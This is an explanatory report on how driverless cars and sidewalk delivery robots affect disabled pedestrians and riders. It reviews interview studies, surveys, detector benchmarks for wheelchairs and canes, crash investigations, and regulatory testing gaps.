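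Judging intent by forward motion could work badly for disabled people. Fowler could put a foot in the road and pull it back, but a wheelchair user at the bottom of a ramp has to roll the whole chair into the street to make the same signal, then reverse uphill if the car keeps coming. Many would sensibly sit still until the car stopped, and the software might treat that as not wanting to cross. A blind pedestrian listening for traffic to stop could have the same problem. Fowler's test didn't cover either case, but anyone could repeat it with a wheelchair user at the same crosswalk.

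Fowler also didn't count human drivers, many of whom he conceded don't stop either, so his test doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse. The available human baseline is for crashes. Waymo's cars can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still fail to stop for people waiting at crosswalks, because driving past people who stay where they are doesn't injure them.

The test is also two years old, and Waymo's software has changed since then. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* described cars in San Francisco that bent traffic laws and seemed impatient with pedestrians. At a four-way stop, one moved off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. The cars may now yield less often at Fowler's crosswalk, but a few anecdotes are not enough evidence to tell.

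A more recent experiment helps explain why a company might not want its cars to yield every time. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a self-driving vehicle while researchers recorded when the pedestrian gave way. They modeled each crossing as a game of chicken, in which both sides approach the same spot, whoever gives way loses time, and they crash if neither does. The model fitted people's behavior best when the penalty for a crash was set equal to losing just three seconds.

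The participants surely valued their safety more than their behavior implied. They probably trusted the vehicle or the researchers to prevent a collision. The researchers made three emergency stops, and nobody was hurt. But if people on real streets became equally bold, a car that always yielded could get stuck at a busy crosswalk. A car that sometimes doesn't yield avoids this, but it puts the people least able to step out and test whether it will stop at a disadvantage. The experiment's pedestrians reached full walking speed within about two meters. Someone who starts slowly, or can't jump back, has good reason to let the car go first.

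### Pickups away from the curb

There is much less evidence about where driverless cars stop for passengers. The Wall Street Journal's article includes a pickup across the street from the rider. In San Francisco, a cyclist sued Waymo, alleging brain and spinal injuries from a collision on February 16, 2025 that involved two of its cars. One had pulled over in the bike lane, according to the lawsuit as reported by The Frisc, a local news site. Austin's parking tickets, most of them for tow-away zones, also show that Waymo's cars sometimes wait where they shouldn't.

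When a car stops in a bad place, a passenger on foot has to cross the road or step down from the curb to reach it. A wheelchair user who can transfer into an ordinary car may need two curb ramps and a crosswalk to reach a car on the far side of the road. If the car stops in a bike lane, the passenger has to get in or out at street level, and the nearest ramp may be at the end of the block. None of these accounts describes a disabled passenger in either situation, and none counts how often a car stops on a crosswalk or in front of a ramp. An observer could collect much of the missing information by measuring, for each pickup, how far the car door was from the curb and from the nearest ramp.

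## What disabled people say in interviews, surveys and design workshops

Disabled people can tell researchers about things that incident logs and street cameras don't record, such as routes they no longer take. But the studies of sidewalk robots are small, and many participants had never encountered a delivery robot. Surveys about driverless cars are larger but include very few people with physical disabilities who have ridden in one.

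### Who took part

For *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021), Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues interviewed 24 people, including disabled residents, activists, city staff and employees of bike and scooter rental companies. Most of the study concerns Seattle and Pittsburgh. Four participants would not let the researchers record them because they feared repercussions for criticizing the industry. The only person who described delivery robots was Ackerman, the wheelchair user from the 2019 Pittsburgh case and a coauthor of the study, so the study adds detail to her account but doesn't independently confirm it.

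The interviews about rental bikes are still relevant because bikes and robots can both block curb ramps. At about 11 one night, a Seattle wheelchair user whom the researchers call Lydia watched a man leave a bike on the ramp Lydia needed. To reach the next ramp, Lydia had to go through part of the street where cars had a green light. Lydia later learned by chance, from another wheelchair user, that security officers on an employer's campus would move badly parked bikes on request. The bike companies' reporting channels worked so poorly that some cities began taking complaints through 311. A low complaint count from those years might only mean people didn't know whom to call.

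The main study of blind pedestrians is *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (Bhat and Zhao, 2022), based on interviews with 17 blind and low-vision people recruited through the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organization. Only six had used or encountered a delivery robot. The rest talked about robot vacuum cleaners and drones.

For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, and then eight people who design, build or study robots. They then held four workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist. The disabled interviewees didn't need to have encountered a delivery robot. The researchers showed them a video of one and asked what they would do, so many of the answers are predictions. The oldest interviewee was 52, although mobility disabilities become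 more common with age.

A group of 15 people will probably include someone with a common problem, but it may miss a rare one. If one wheelchair user in ten has difficulty with robots, a random sample of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one who does. If the difficulty affects one in a hundred, the chance is 14%. These participants were volunteers, not a random sample, so their answers can't show how common a problem is.

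### Getting past a robot

All 15 of Han and colleagues' interviewees worried about losing sidewalk space, and ten described how they would cope. Five would back up and leave the sidewalk to let the robot pass. Three, including one of those five, would go onto grass or uneven ground. One would shelter beside a house or shop, and two would change their route. Some of these choices are risky, since a wheelchair can sink into wet grass and someone who leaves the sidewalk may not be able to get back onto it. None of these responses would appear in an injury log unless someone got hurt.

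Three interviewees pointed out that when a robot stops to let them pass, it may stop in their path. They would then have to steer around it, which takes effort and precision in a manual wheelchair.

Fourteen of the 15 participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on a sidewalk. Two said they would hesitate to go through the gaps between the robots, because the width was hard to judge and the robots might move. People may react differently to real robots than to a picture, but two years later a cluster of Coco robots filled a sidewalk in Chicago.

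Blind participants also described having trouble working out what they had encountered. Thomas, who is 79 and blind, was walking alone in downtown San Francisco when he heard something between bursts of traffic noise. His cane touched a moving box, which then seemed to stop. He reached out to feel it and guessed that it was a delivery robot. Ara, who has low vision, walked into a delivery robot with the sun in her face.

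Participants in Bhat and Zhao's study nevertheless gave delivery robots an average safety score of 5.4 out of 7. Ara worried less about being hurt than about a robot breaking her cane, which would leave her with "a bigger problem". An activist told Bennett and colleagues that blind people in Seattle had already broken canes on rental bikes. A crash log would probably list a broken cane as minor property damage, if at all, but the cane's owner may have no safe way to get home.

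Another blind participant, Rose, had heard of guide dogs and robots each waiting for the other to move. Her account was secondhand, but it matches what happened when Girma and her guide dog stood in front of a robot in California.

### Asking a robot to move

Nine of the 15 people with mobility disabilities wanted robots to announce themselves when they turn, change speed or approach. All of Bhat and Zhao's participants suggested a distinctive sound. Choosing a sound that suits everyone is harder. One blind participant was highly sensitive to noise. Several robots beeping on a crowded sidewalk would be hard to tell apart, and blind pedestrians also need to hear traffic. A spoken warning may not reach someone who is deafblind. One wheelchair user noted that a left-turn arrow on a screen doesn't make clear who is supposed to move.

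People also wanted to tell the robot what to do, above all to get off the sidewalk or out of a curb ramp. Han and colleagues asked about several ways of doing this, and participants liked something about each. Some of the drawbacks below came up in the workshops or follow from the robots' low height.

| Way to signal the robot | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The person can keep moving | The robot may misunderstand some accents |
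| Touchscreen | Instructions can be clear | A low screen is hard to read and reach |
| Physical button | One press can stand for a complex command | The person has to get close enough to press it |
| Phone app | Nobody has to touch the robot | Some people can't use a phone while moving |
| Hand gesture | Some people already gesture to drivers | The robot has to recognize the gesture |

A robot could offer more than one of these, but each requires some effort from the pedestrian. One interviewee warned that robots would "quickly fall out of favor" if people had to stop and spend time dealing with them. Reena, a blind participant in the earlier study, didn't know whether to treat a robot like a car or wait for it to pass. If she was supposed to do anything unusual, she said, "it needs to become standardized common knowledge, or it needs to tell me."

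Some participants wanted robots to recognize disabled people without being asked. Two would have liked a sign that the robot had noticed their wheelchair or slower pace. Thomas wanted driverless vehicles to identify blind people, wheelchair users, older people and dog handlers. People would then not have to explain themselves to a machine, but a company's cameras would be sorting pedestrians by disability. John, who has low vision, found it distressing that somebody might be watching a blind person who can't see them.

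A stuck robot may not be able to follow instructions, so two interviewees asked for a direct way to contact its operator. If the operator was busy, they wanted the robot to tell bystanders how to switch it off and move it. In one of the workshops, Lily, who uses canes, and a robotics researcher designed a cargo carrier that strangers could move out of the way when its user wasn't with it. A delivery company might worry about theft, but people would only need to be able to move the robot a few feet, without opening it. For a wheelchair user to move it, the robot would have to travel under its own power.

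### How robot builders responded

Lily also wanted the carrier to adjust its height, because stretching or bending could make her lose her balance. The researcher thought a robot that changed shape might frighten older people. Lily agreed that it might but insisted on the feature, which stayed in the design.

The roboticists in Han and colleagues' interviews all favored involving disabled people early. An engineer at a large company said this often doesn't happen because the company did "high impact, low effort tasks first" and measured impact by the number of people affected, so work that helped a small group got lower priority. A product manager at a start-up cited money, saying that some firms would run out before they built their first robot. These two worked on home and cleaning robots, so their accounts don't show how Starship or Serve sets its priorities.

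A policy strategist at a bike and scooter rental company told Bennett and colleagues that if companies waited for adequate streets before launching, cities would do nothing. Events in Seattle partly support this. The launch there did prompt improvements, and by 2019 the city was auditing how companies' vehicles were parked, penalizing the companies, and spending permit fees on new parking spaces. But this came after a lot of unpaid work by people whose way the launch had blocked. Blind activists had gone to council meetings and contacted the local news. At one meeting held to hear their concerns, the organizers asked for questions handwritten on cards, and a blind activist had to demand that people be allowed to speak.

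### What blind riders gain from driverless cars

Blind people are much keener on driverless cars than sighted people. In *Navigating Toward AI*, Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults for the American Foundation for the Blind, a nonprofit, including 1,070 with a disability or chronic health condition. Among blind and low-vision people, 47% called the development of driverless cars extremely important, compared with 12% of sighted people. The sample was better educated than the country as a whole and included an unusually large share of blind people, so its overall results aren't national estimates, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be a quirk of sampling.

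The obvious reason is that 83% of the blind and low-vision participants didn't drive. Ruben Brunt, who was born with a rare eye disorder, sometimes travels an hour to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo, according to The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026). He likes choosing the music and being alone in the car. Other blind riders mention safety, because they can't see what a human driver is doing.

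Driverless cars also have no driver to turn away a guide dog. Claire Stanley, who is legally blind and works for the American Council of the Blind, described having to "battle" for Uber and Lyft drivers to accept hers. Both companies require drivers to take service animals, but some refuse. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) reports that some people think they won't get another dog when their current one retires because of these refusals. Someone who gives up a guide dog for this reason also loses its help on foot, so a reliable ride could matter beyond the trip.

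Getting to and from the car is often harder than the ride. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people in the survey who had ridden in a self-driving car, 17 (49%) found it fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, missed having sound cues and were sometimes let out far from their destination. One had been dropped "nowhere near my actual destination more times than I can count". Brunt found a Waymo by using the app to make it play a melody, but that doesn't help at drop-off. Not all the survey's riders were describing driverless cars, since about 41% of the 165 had been in a self-driving Tesla, which in 2025 generally had someone at the wheel.

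Cost limits the benefit too. Waymo rides cost about 30% more on average than rides with other services. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and travels with a service dog, said they cost almost three times as much. In the survey, 22% of disabled riders said they couldn't afford to ride again, compared with 14% of nondisabled riders.

Some of the enthusiasm reaches the public through Waymo. The Star reports that the company has given money to some disability organizations and uses blind riders' stories in its publicity. Its website features Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, taking his first car ride alone. The federation's own account, *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat* (2026), describes a close working relationship with the company. These ties are a reason to treat the organizations' endorsements with some care. They don't explain why Brunt spends an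 hour getting to a Waymo, or the survey results, which came from research supported by the Ford Foundation, a charity independent of Waymo.

### Wheelchair users who can't get in

Of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey, nine had ridden in a self-driving car. If they had ridden at the same rate as everyone else surveyed, the number would have been about 16. Heydarian and colleagues attribute the low number to cars without ramps, room for large mobility aids, or a way for riders to secure a wheelchair by themselves. These barriers are very likely part of the reason, although few people in the survey had ridden in a self-driving car at all.

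A power wheelchair user who tried a demonstration car with a fold-out ramp said that it had to stop beside the curb. If the car's floor is 14 inches above the road and the ramp is five feet long, the ramp rises about one inch for every four inches of length when it rests on the street. When it rests on a six-inch curb, it rises about one inch for every seven and a half, which is still steep but much easier to climb. Even an accessible car could therefore be unusable if it picks up passengers in the bike lane.

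Forty-three percent of the people with physical disabilities didn't drive, so many of them could benefit from a driverless car they could board. For now, a wheelchair user who can't transfer to a car seat may have to deal with driverless cars at crosswalks and curb ramps yet be unable to ride in one.

Disability organizations that support driverless cars make different demands. On February 2, 2026, the National Federation of the Blind's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026) called for a national framework for the cars, and the American Council of the Blind (2026) wrote to the same senators in support of one. In a letter about Waymo's plans for Washington, DC, Stanley urged officials to let the company run its cars without a human driver. The American Foundation for the Blind also wants driverless cars in the city, but asked the city's council to require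 accessibility now, "not after thousands of vehicles are already on the road." It wants operators to provide more wheelchair-accessible vehicles over time, and eventually to make driverless ones wheelchair-accessible too. It also wants deafblind passengers to be able to reach an operator or communicate with first responders through their own phones, since they may be unable to use the car's speaker or screen.

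Disabled people in the survey supported public transportation much more than any kind of car. 92% called good public transportation extremely important, while 22% said the same of developing driverless cars. People can want both, but a city that cut bus service because robotaxis had arrived would go against what most of them said.

### Deliveries and hazard alerts

Twelve of the 15 people in Han and colleagues' first set of interviews were interested in using delivery robots, even though all 15 worried about sharing the sidewalk with them. Most thought delivery alone wasn't enough to justify the robots and were keener on ones that could clear snow or report potholes. In the workshops, the four pairs designed a cargo carrier, a grocery fetcher, a crosswalk guide and a snowplow. None chose a robot that brings restaurant meals, but the researchers had asked for designs that put accessibility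 first.

The grocery fetcher shows why someone might prefer a robot to a human helper. Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair, could collect about five items in 20 minutes with a person's help. The roboticist in the pair said a robot would be slower, but Adrianne didn't mind if it took three times as long, because she felt she was imposing when she asked people for help. For the same reason, some people who find it hard to leave home may prefer a delivery robot to asking a neighbor. But a sidewalk robot usually waits outside, and some wheelchair users can't reach down into it. Ara, who had ordered by robot, also wanted it to confirm aloud that she had taken the right order. None of these studies measured whether robots helped mostly housebound people get more of what they need.

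Blind people can ride in driverless cars, but they often encounter delivery robots only as obstacles. In July, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed a resolution on the accessibility of delivery robots. Clark warned in *Micro-Mobility Utility Devices*, on the website of the Canadian blindness organization CNIB, that the robots can be hazardous to pedestrians on crowded sidewalks.

Coco's hazard alerts are meant to make its robots useful to blind people who never order anything. When a robot meets an obstacle, Coco's map records it for a set time, perhaps six hours for a fallen scooter or a week for construction, as Gioino reports. BlindSquare, the navigation app, then speaks a warning about 10 meters before the user gets there. Users can report that an obstacle has gone. The service started in Helsinki with a European Union grant and is live in Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami and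 Jersey City, according to Hot 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*

Coco also says that its data showed three places in the Venice neighborhood of Los Angeles where new curb ramps would connect the whole area for wheelchair users, and that the city built them. If so, the ramps are a lasting benefit that wheelchair users can enjoy without an app.

These descriptions come from the two companies, and neither has published a trial with blind pedestrians. At a normal walking pace, 10 meters gives about seven seconds' notice, but a phone's location can be off by several meters among tall buildings. The map also covers only streets where Coco delivers, and it can't include a scooter that fell over after the last robot passed. A blind pedestrian would still need a cane or guide dog to find the obstacle. The companies gave scooters, construction, parked cars and bad curbs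 as examples of hazards, but not Coco's own robots.

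## Laboratory and simulation tests of how machines see wheelchairs, canes and emergency lights

Some of the disabled people Han and colleagues interviewed wanted robots to notice a wheelchair or a slower pace without being told. Software trained on enough pictures of wheelchairs can already recognize them, but canes are much harder to recognize. A machine that recognizes a wheelchair user may still predict the person's movement incorrectly or have no rule for making room.

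### From sensor readings to a predicted path

A detector is a program that has learned from human-labeled examples to find objects in camera images or lidar's laser measurements. It draws a box around each object and gives it a label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The machine ignores anything that scores below a set threshold. Other software tracks each object and uses its speed and direction to predict where it will go.

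An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 because several of these steps went wrong together. She was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation crashes, describes how the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". Based on the label, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that anything labeled "other" would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

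| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

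The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but none of these predictions was that she would keep walking across the road. At 45 miles an hour, the car would have needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so by the last line of the table it could no longer stop in time.

Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm. If braking within the limits could not prevent a crash, the car would only warn its human operator and slow gradually. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the software to take earlier positions into account and to brake even when it could only soften a collision.

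Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, wasn't disabled, but a wheelchair user is also a person combined with wheels. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) asked in *Disability, Bias, and AI* whether such a system would misclassify people in wheelchairs and on scooters in the same way. It could, although a wrong label is much less dangerous if the software keeps track of where the person has been.

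### The friend who travels backward

Training adjusts a detector to make fewer mistakes across all its examples, so mistakes about a rare group have little effect. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 people in a set of training pictures use wheelchairs. A detector that mislabeled all of them and got everyone else right would be 99.9% accurate, and a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the failure.

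Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design center at OCAD University in Toronto, saw a further problem in how developers prepare their data, because they often remove unusual examples as "noise" to make the main patterns stand out. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), she described a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backward with his feet, looking over his shoulder. He moves faster than most pedestrians and doesn't travel in a straight line. People misread this too, and strangers at intersections sometimes grab the chair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk.

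According to the disability rights organization DREDF (2022), a researcher later tested a driving model with images of a friend who travels backward in this way. The model didn't recognize the friend as a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the intersection, into the friend. DREDF doesn't name the researcher. It was probably Treviranus, though DREDF refers to the friend as a woman. *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023), an anonymous set of study notes from 1Cademy, adds that later models, trained to recognize wheelchair users, hit the friend with "greater confidence" because they predicted that wheelchairs would roll forward.

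This evidence is thin. Neither account names the models or gives the number of trials, and DREDF itself calls the evidence anecdotal. The detail about greater confidence comes from the weaker source. But the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a wheelchair user backs into a crosswalk at 5 feet a second, facing the sidewalk. Software that predicts a wheelchair will move the way it faces would place this person 10 feet closer to the sidewalk after two seconds. They would actually be 10 feet farther into the road, so the prediction would be off by 20 feet, or nearly two traffic lanes. Training the software on more pictures of wheelchairs rolling forward would only reinforce the error. Software that measured the chair's actual movement over half a second could correct it.

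For a related reason, Whittaker and colleagues doubted that adding categories to a dataset would be enough. Disability takes many forms, some invisible or changeable within a day, and more detailed labels may require more surveillance. They also quoted the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who pointed out that human drivers constantly hit wheelchair users they fail to notice. An imperfect detector could still do better than that, but only testing it on wheelchair users can show whether it does.

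### How well detectors find wheelchairs, canes and walkers

Researchers have built several sets of labeled images for such tests.

| Dataset | Images | Setting | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Aids | 17,079 | Hospitals and other indoor spaces | No streets |
| X-World (2021) | About 72,000 | Computer simulation | Simplified scenes |
| PMMA (2026) | Over 28,000 | A parking lot in Montreal | Students acted as disabled people |
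| Wheelchair Configuration Image Dataset (2026) | 467 | Various | Meant only for testing |

The oldest of these, Mobility Aids, distinguishes people in wheelchairs, on crutches and with walking frames, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that its indoor scenes limit its use outdoors. Disabled people are also far more common in it than on a street. Its test images show 1,993 people using wheelchairs on their own and 6,208 pedestrians, about one for every three, according to the counts in *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024). The higher proportion helps a detector learn, but it makes mistakes about disabled people seem more common than they would be in practice.

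X-World addresses the shortage of pictures by generating them. A simulation can put a wheelchair user in front of a car thousands of times, in any light, without endangering anyone. But it can contain only what its programmers thought to include, so a person traveling backward would appear only if someone thought to add one.

For the Polytechnique Montréal Mobility Aids dataset (*PMMA*), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) mounted cameras on 13-foot poles and filmed graduate students using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. They trained seven detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines the share of people it finds with the share of the boxes it draws around people that are correct. A box is correct only if it has the right label and fits closely enough around the person. A perfect detector scores 100%.

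| Person in the picture | Worst to best of seven detectors | Best score if a box needs only to overlap by half |
|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 23.1% to 44.1% | 66.2% |
| Cane | 4.7% to 14.0% | 26.5% |
| Walking with a walker | 8.4% to 52.2% | 71.6% |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 34.9% to 72.2% | 88.9% |
| In a wheelchair with someone pushing, counted together | 42.2% to 74.4% | 98.3% |

Wheelchair users were easier to detect than people with no mobility aid. A wheelchair is large and has a distinctive shape, so a detector can recognize it easily once the training pictures include enough of them. Canes are thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with people who had no mobility aid. This confusion probably also explains the mediocre scores for people without aids.

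Software that misclassifies a blind person as sighted has still detected a person and will still stop, so a low score for canes doesn't mean that a machine would run into a cane user. But the software won't register that the pedestrian can't see the machine, so nothing will prompt it to speak or keep farther away. Starship attributes its robots' trouble with white canes partly to how rarely they encounter them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Montreal detectors were trained on thousands of pictures of cane users.

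Some of the scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on two recordings, after training them on other parts of the first but none of the second. When they added software to follow each person through the video, the best score for following cane users was above 60% on the first recording but below 10% on the second. The detectors may have learned to recognize particular students on a particular afternoon rather than canes. A sidewalk in a new city would be more like the second recording, or harder. The detector with the highest overall score also did worse on partly hidden people, scoring 13%, compared with 56% for people in full view. It still found most of the partly hidden people, so labeling them wrongly was probably a larger problem than missing them.

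*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) used the newest dataset to test whether software could tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, which would help an accessible car prepare for its passenger. A common type of image software did well on clean pictures but worse on strongly blurred ones. The distinction also matters on sidewalks, because a power wheelchair can weigh several hundred pounds and bystanders can't easily lift it around a robot.

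None of these tests directly measures a commercial machine. Companies don't publish their detection software, so researchers test open models instead. Commercial systems don't necessarily share those models' flaws, because a company can start from an open model and then train it on millions of its own pictures, and driverless cars usually have lidar as well as cameras. Dr. Zhang, a King's College London researcher, therefore went too far in arguing, after one such test of pedestrian detectors, that driverless car companies build on the same open models and "must also have similar issues", as the trade publication Just Auto reported. Liu and colleagues note that Waymo's public dataset doesn't separate pedestrians with mobility aids from others, but the company may well do so in its private data. The open tests are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how often a particular robot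 fails.

### Flashing lights, sirens and hand signals

Emergency lights can interfere with a camera when it is most needed. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated why Teslas using driver assistance had crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented cases. They filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with blue and red emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four open object detectors on the video.

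The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but with the lights on, three detectors' scores repeatedly dropped below 0.4 as the glare changed with each flash. In one pair of frames, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. A system that ignored everything below 0.5 would detect the car only intermittently. Feldman and colleagues found that software that tracks objects between frames didn't solve the problem. The effect was worst in the dark, and it appeared in footage from all seven driver-assistance systems they tested.

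Existing glare-removal programs made the pictures look better but didn't help the detectors much, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers had more success with a system that cleans the image, runs a detector trained on emergency lights, and combines its results with those of the original detector. The system raised average confidence by 0.20 on two of the detectors and could process 30 to 50 frames a second.

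Feldman and colleagues didn't have access to Tesla's own detector, and investigators had already identified distracted drivers as a main cause of the crashes. Robotaxis are also better protected than the cars in this test, because camera glare doesn't hide a fire engine from lidar or radar. But lidar can't detect whether the engine's lights are flashing, so a robotaxi still needs cameras to distinguish an engine at a fire from one parked for another reason.

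A car's microphones can pick up an ambulance's siren before the ambulance is in view of any camera. If two microphones are three feet apart, sound from one side reaches the nearer one up to 2.7 milliseconds earlier, and the software can estimate the siren's direction from the delay. Echoes from tall buildings can make this estimate wrong. Even a correct estimate doesn't show which way the ambulance will turn or where the car can get out of its way.

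Hand signals need more interpretation because one picture of a raised arm could show an officer stopping traffic or partway through waving it on. The software has to analyze a sequence of pictures and work out which car the officer means. A high score on clips of one officer facing the camera would be weak evidence that the software could handle a scene like the one in Austin, where cars sat through several cycles of a traffic light while responders waved them on.

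Better detection would not have prevented every blockage in Austin either. Waymo said the car on Nueces Street had detected the ambulance it blocked.

### What happens when a robot hits someone

A robot has the strongest reason to stop when it would otherwise hit someone. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) ran a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 6.9 miles an hour. From the forces on the child dummy, they estimated a 14% risk of serious injury to the head, 20% to the neck and 50% to the chest. The adult's main risk from the impact itself was a broken shin, at 33%. Both the child and the adult also risked severe head injuries from falling to the ground.

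Keeping the collision speed below 3.3 miles an hour brought the injury risks from the impact under 5%. A collision's energy rises with the square of the speed, so slowing from 6.9 to 3.3 miles an hour cuts it by about three-quarters.

The relevant speed in a collision is the robot's speed relative to the person. A Starship robot traveling at 4 miles an hour toward someone walking at 3 closes the gap at 7, about the speed of the test. If both are moving in the same direction, the difference is only 1. The injury risks in the study don't transfer directly to a Starship robot, because weight, height and shape also matter. But the comparison shows why slowing down near people is worthwhile even for a robot no faster than a brisk walker. Serve's fastest model can reach 11 miles an hour, and at that speed it carries about two and a half times as much energy as at 6.9.

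The dummies represented an adult and a child, so the study has no figures for someone on crutches or in a wheelchair. A person with poor balance may fall after a much lighter bump, and the fall may do more harm than the bump itself. These results are a good reason to make robots move slowly and carefully near disabled people.

### Seeing someone and making room

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck the pedestrian and dragged them along the road. The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for 38 seconds, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). It predicted 4.8 seconds before it hit the pedestrian that their path and the other car's could cross. But its software did not consider collisions between other parties, so this prediction could not make the robotaxi slow down. A sharper camera wouldn't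 have helped at that point, because the software already had the necessary information.

The same gap can occur at a curb ramp, for example when a delivery robot is waiting on the ramp as a wheelchair user crosses the street toward it.

| What the robot gets right | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| It detects someone approaching | It labels them as a pedestrian who can step around it |
| It recognizes a wheelchair user | It predicts that they will go another way |
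| It predicts that they will use the ramp | It has no rule telling it to leave |
| It has such a rule | There is no free space behind it, or the operator who must approve the move is busy |

A detection score covers only the first two rows. A hypothetical robot that recognizes 90% of wheelchair users and clears the ramp in time for half of those it recognizes would make room for 45 users in 100. Raising recognition to 99% would help about five more. Keeping recognition at 90% but clearing the ramp in time for 90% of those recognized would help 36 more.

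Since the incident in Pittsburgh, Starship has worked on how its robots recognize wheelchair users and make room for them. To find out how well the robots now do both, a tester would have to time how long a wheelchair user waits, from coming into view until the path is clear.

A robot designed to make room also needs a way to estimate how much room is enough. *Passable for Whom?*, a November 2026 study of this problem, draws on 8,883 judgments by people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters. They looked at street pictures of obstacles, damaged surfaces and missing curb ramps and said whether they could get past. They answered yes half the time, no 38% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When the researchers grouped the answers by picture and type of mobility aid, at least 80% of people agreed in only 36 of 260 groups. On one obstacle, manual wheelchair users were split while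 cane users largely agreed.

The pictures showed fixed barriers, and people might judge a robot differently because it could start moving as they squeezed by. But the disagreement suggests that a gap one person can get through may stop another in the same model of chair, so a robot that recognizes a manual wheelchair and looks up a standard width probably still can't be sure that its user can pass.

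## Why testing before deployment missed these harms

Waymo's first safety report, Waymo (2017), says its cars had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation by the fall of 2017. Starship's robots spent a summer at the University of Pittsburgh with handlers following them before they ran alone. Neither round of testing prevented the blockages that followed. The tests may have included too few of the people affected, or staff may have cleared the machines before anyone noticed a problem. Companies may also have counted stops as successes, tested with fleets too small to overload their remote staff, or left out people who could have warned them.

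### What companies tested and what regulators required

California first allowed tests without a driver in April 2018. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, lists the state's requirements. A company had to state the conditions its cars were designed to drive in, train its test drivers, protect the cars against cyberattack and keep a communication link to each one. It also had to give police a plan for interacting with the cars. To charge passengers, the company itself had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road, and the state set no minimum number of test miles. None of the eight provisions in the list mentions disabled pedestrians.

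During testing, a company had to report each year how far its cars had driven themselves, how often the self-driving system had disengaged, and why. Companies didn't have to report this for cars in commercial service, so the state asked for less information about a car's difficulties after launch than before.

Since April 2026, a company has had to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can test or deploy an ordinary car without one. That is too few miles to reliably reveal blockages. At San Francisco's 2023 rate of roughly one reported incident per 60,000 miles, a company would have a 43% chance of finishing those miles without a reported incident.

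Waymo's preparation for emergencies went beyond the permit rules. It wrote a guide for first responders in 2018, before launching its ride service, after what it calls extensive dialogue with public safety officials. Waymo announced in December 2024 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed its first responder program and taken part in tests on a closed course (Waymo, 2024). The reviewers confirmed that the cars could recognize officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, how often the cars failed, or the test conditions, such as whether an officer ever waved a car on in the dark with a crowd nearby.

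TÜV SÜD later audited Waymo's remote assistance, and Waymo (2025) published the favorable result in November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. The auditors watched operations for several days and compared the company's policies and practices with guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium. The announcement mentions training and procedures but no trial of a citywide surge in requests. An audit like this can catch departures from industry guidance, but it will probably miss problems the guidance doesn't cover. Both reviews came years after the public service began, so neither was a condition of launch.

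Outside reviews can be narrower than they sound. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, an outside investigation examined how the company handled the crash. It explicitly excluded the safety of the cars, according to software engineer Luu's notes on the report.

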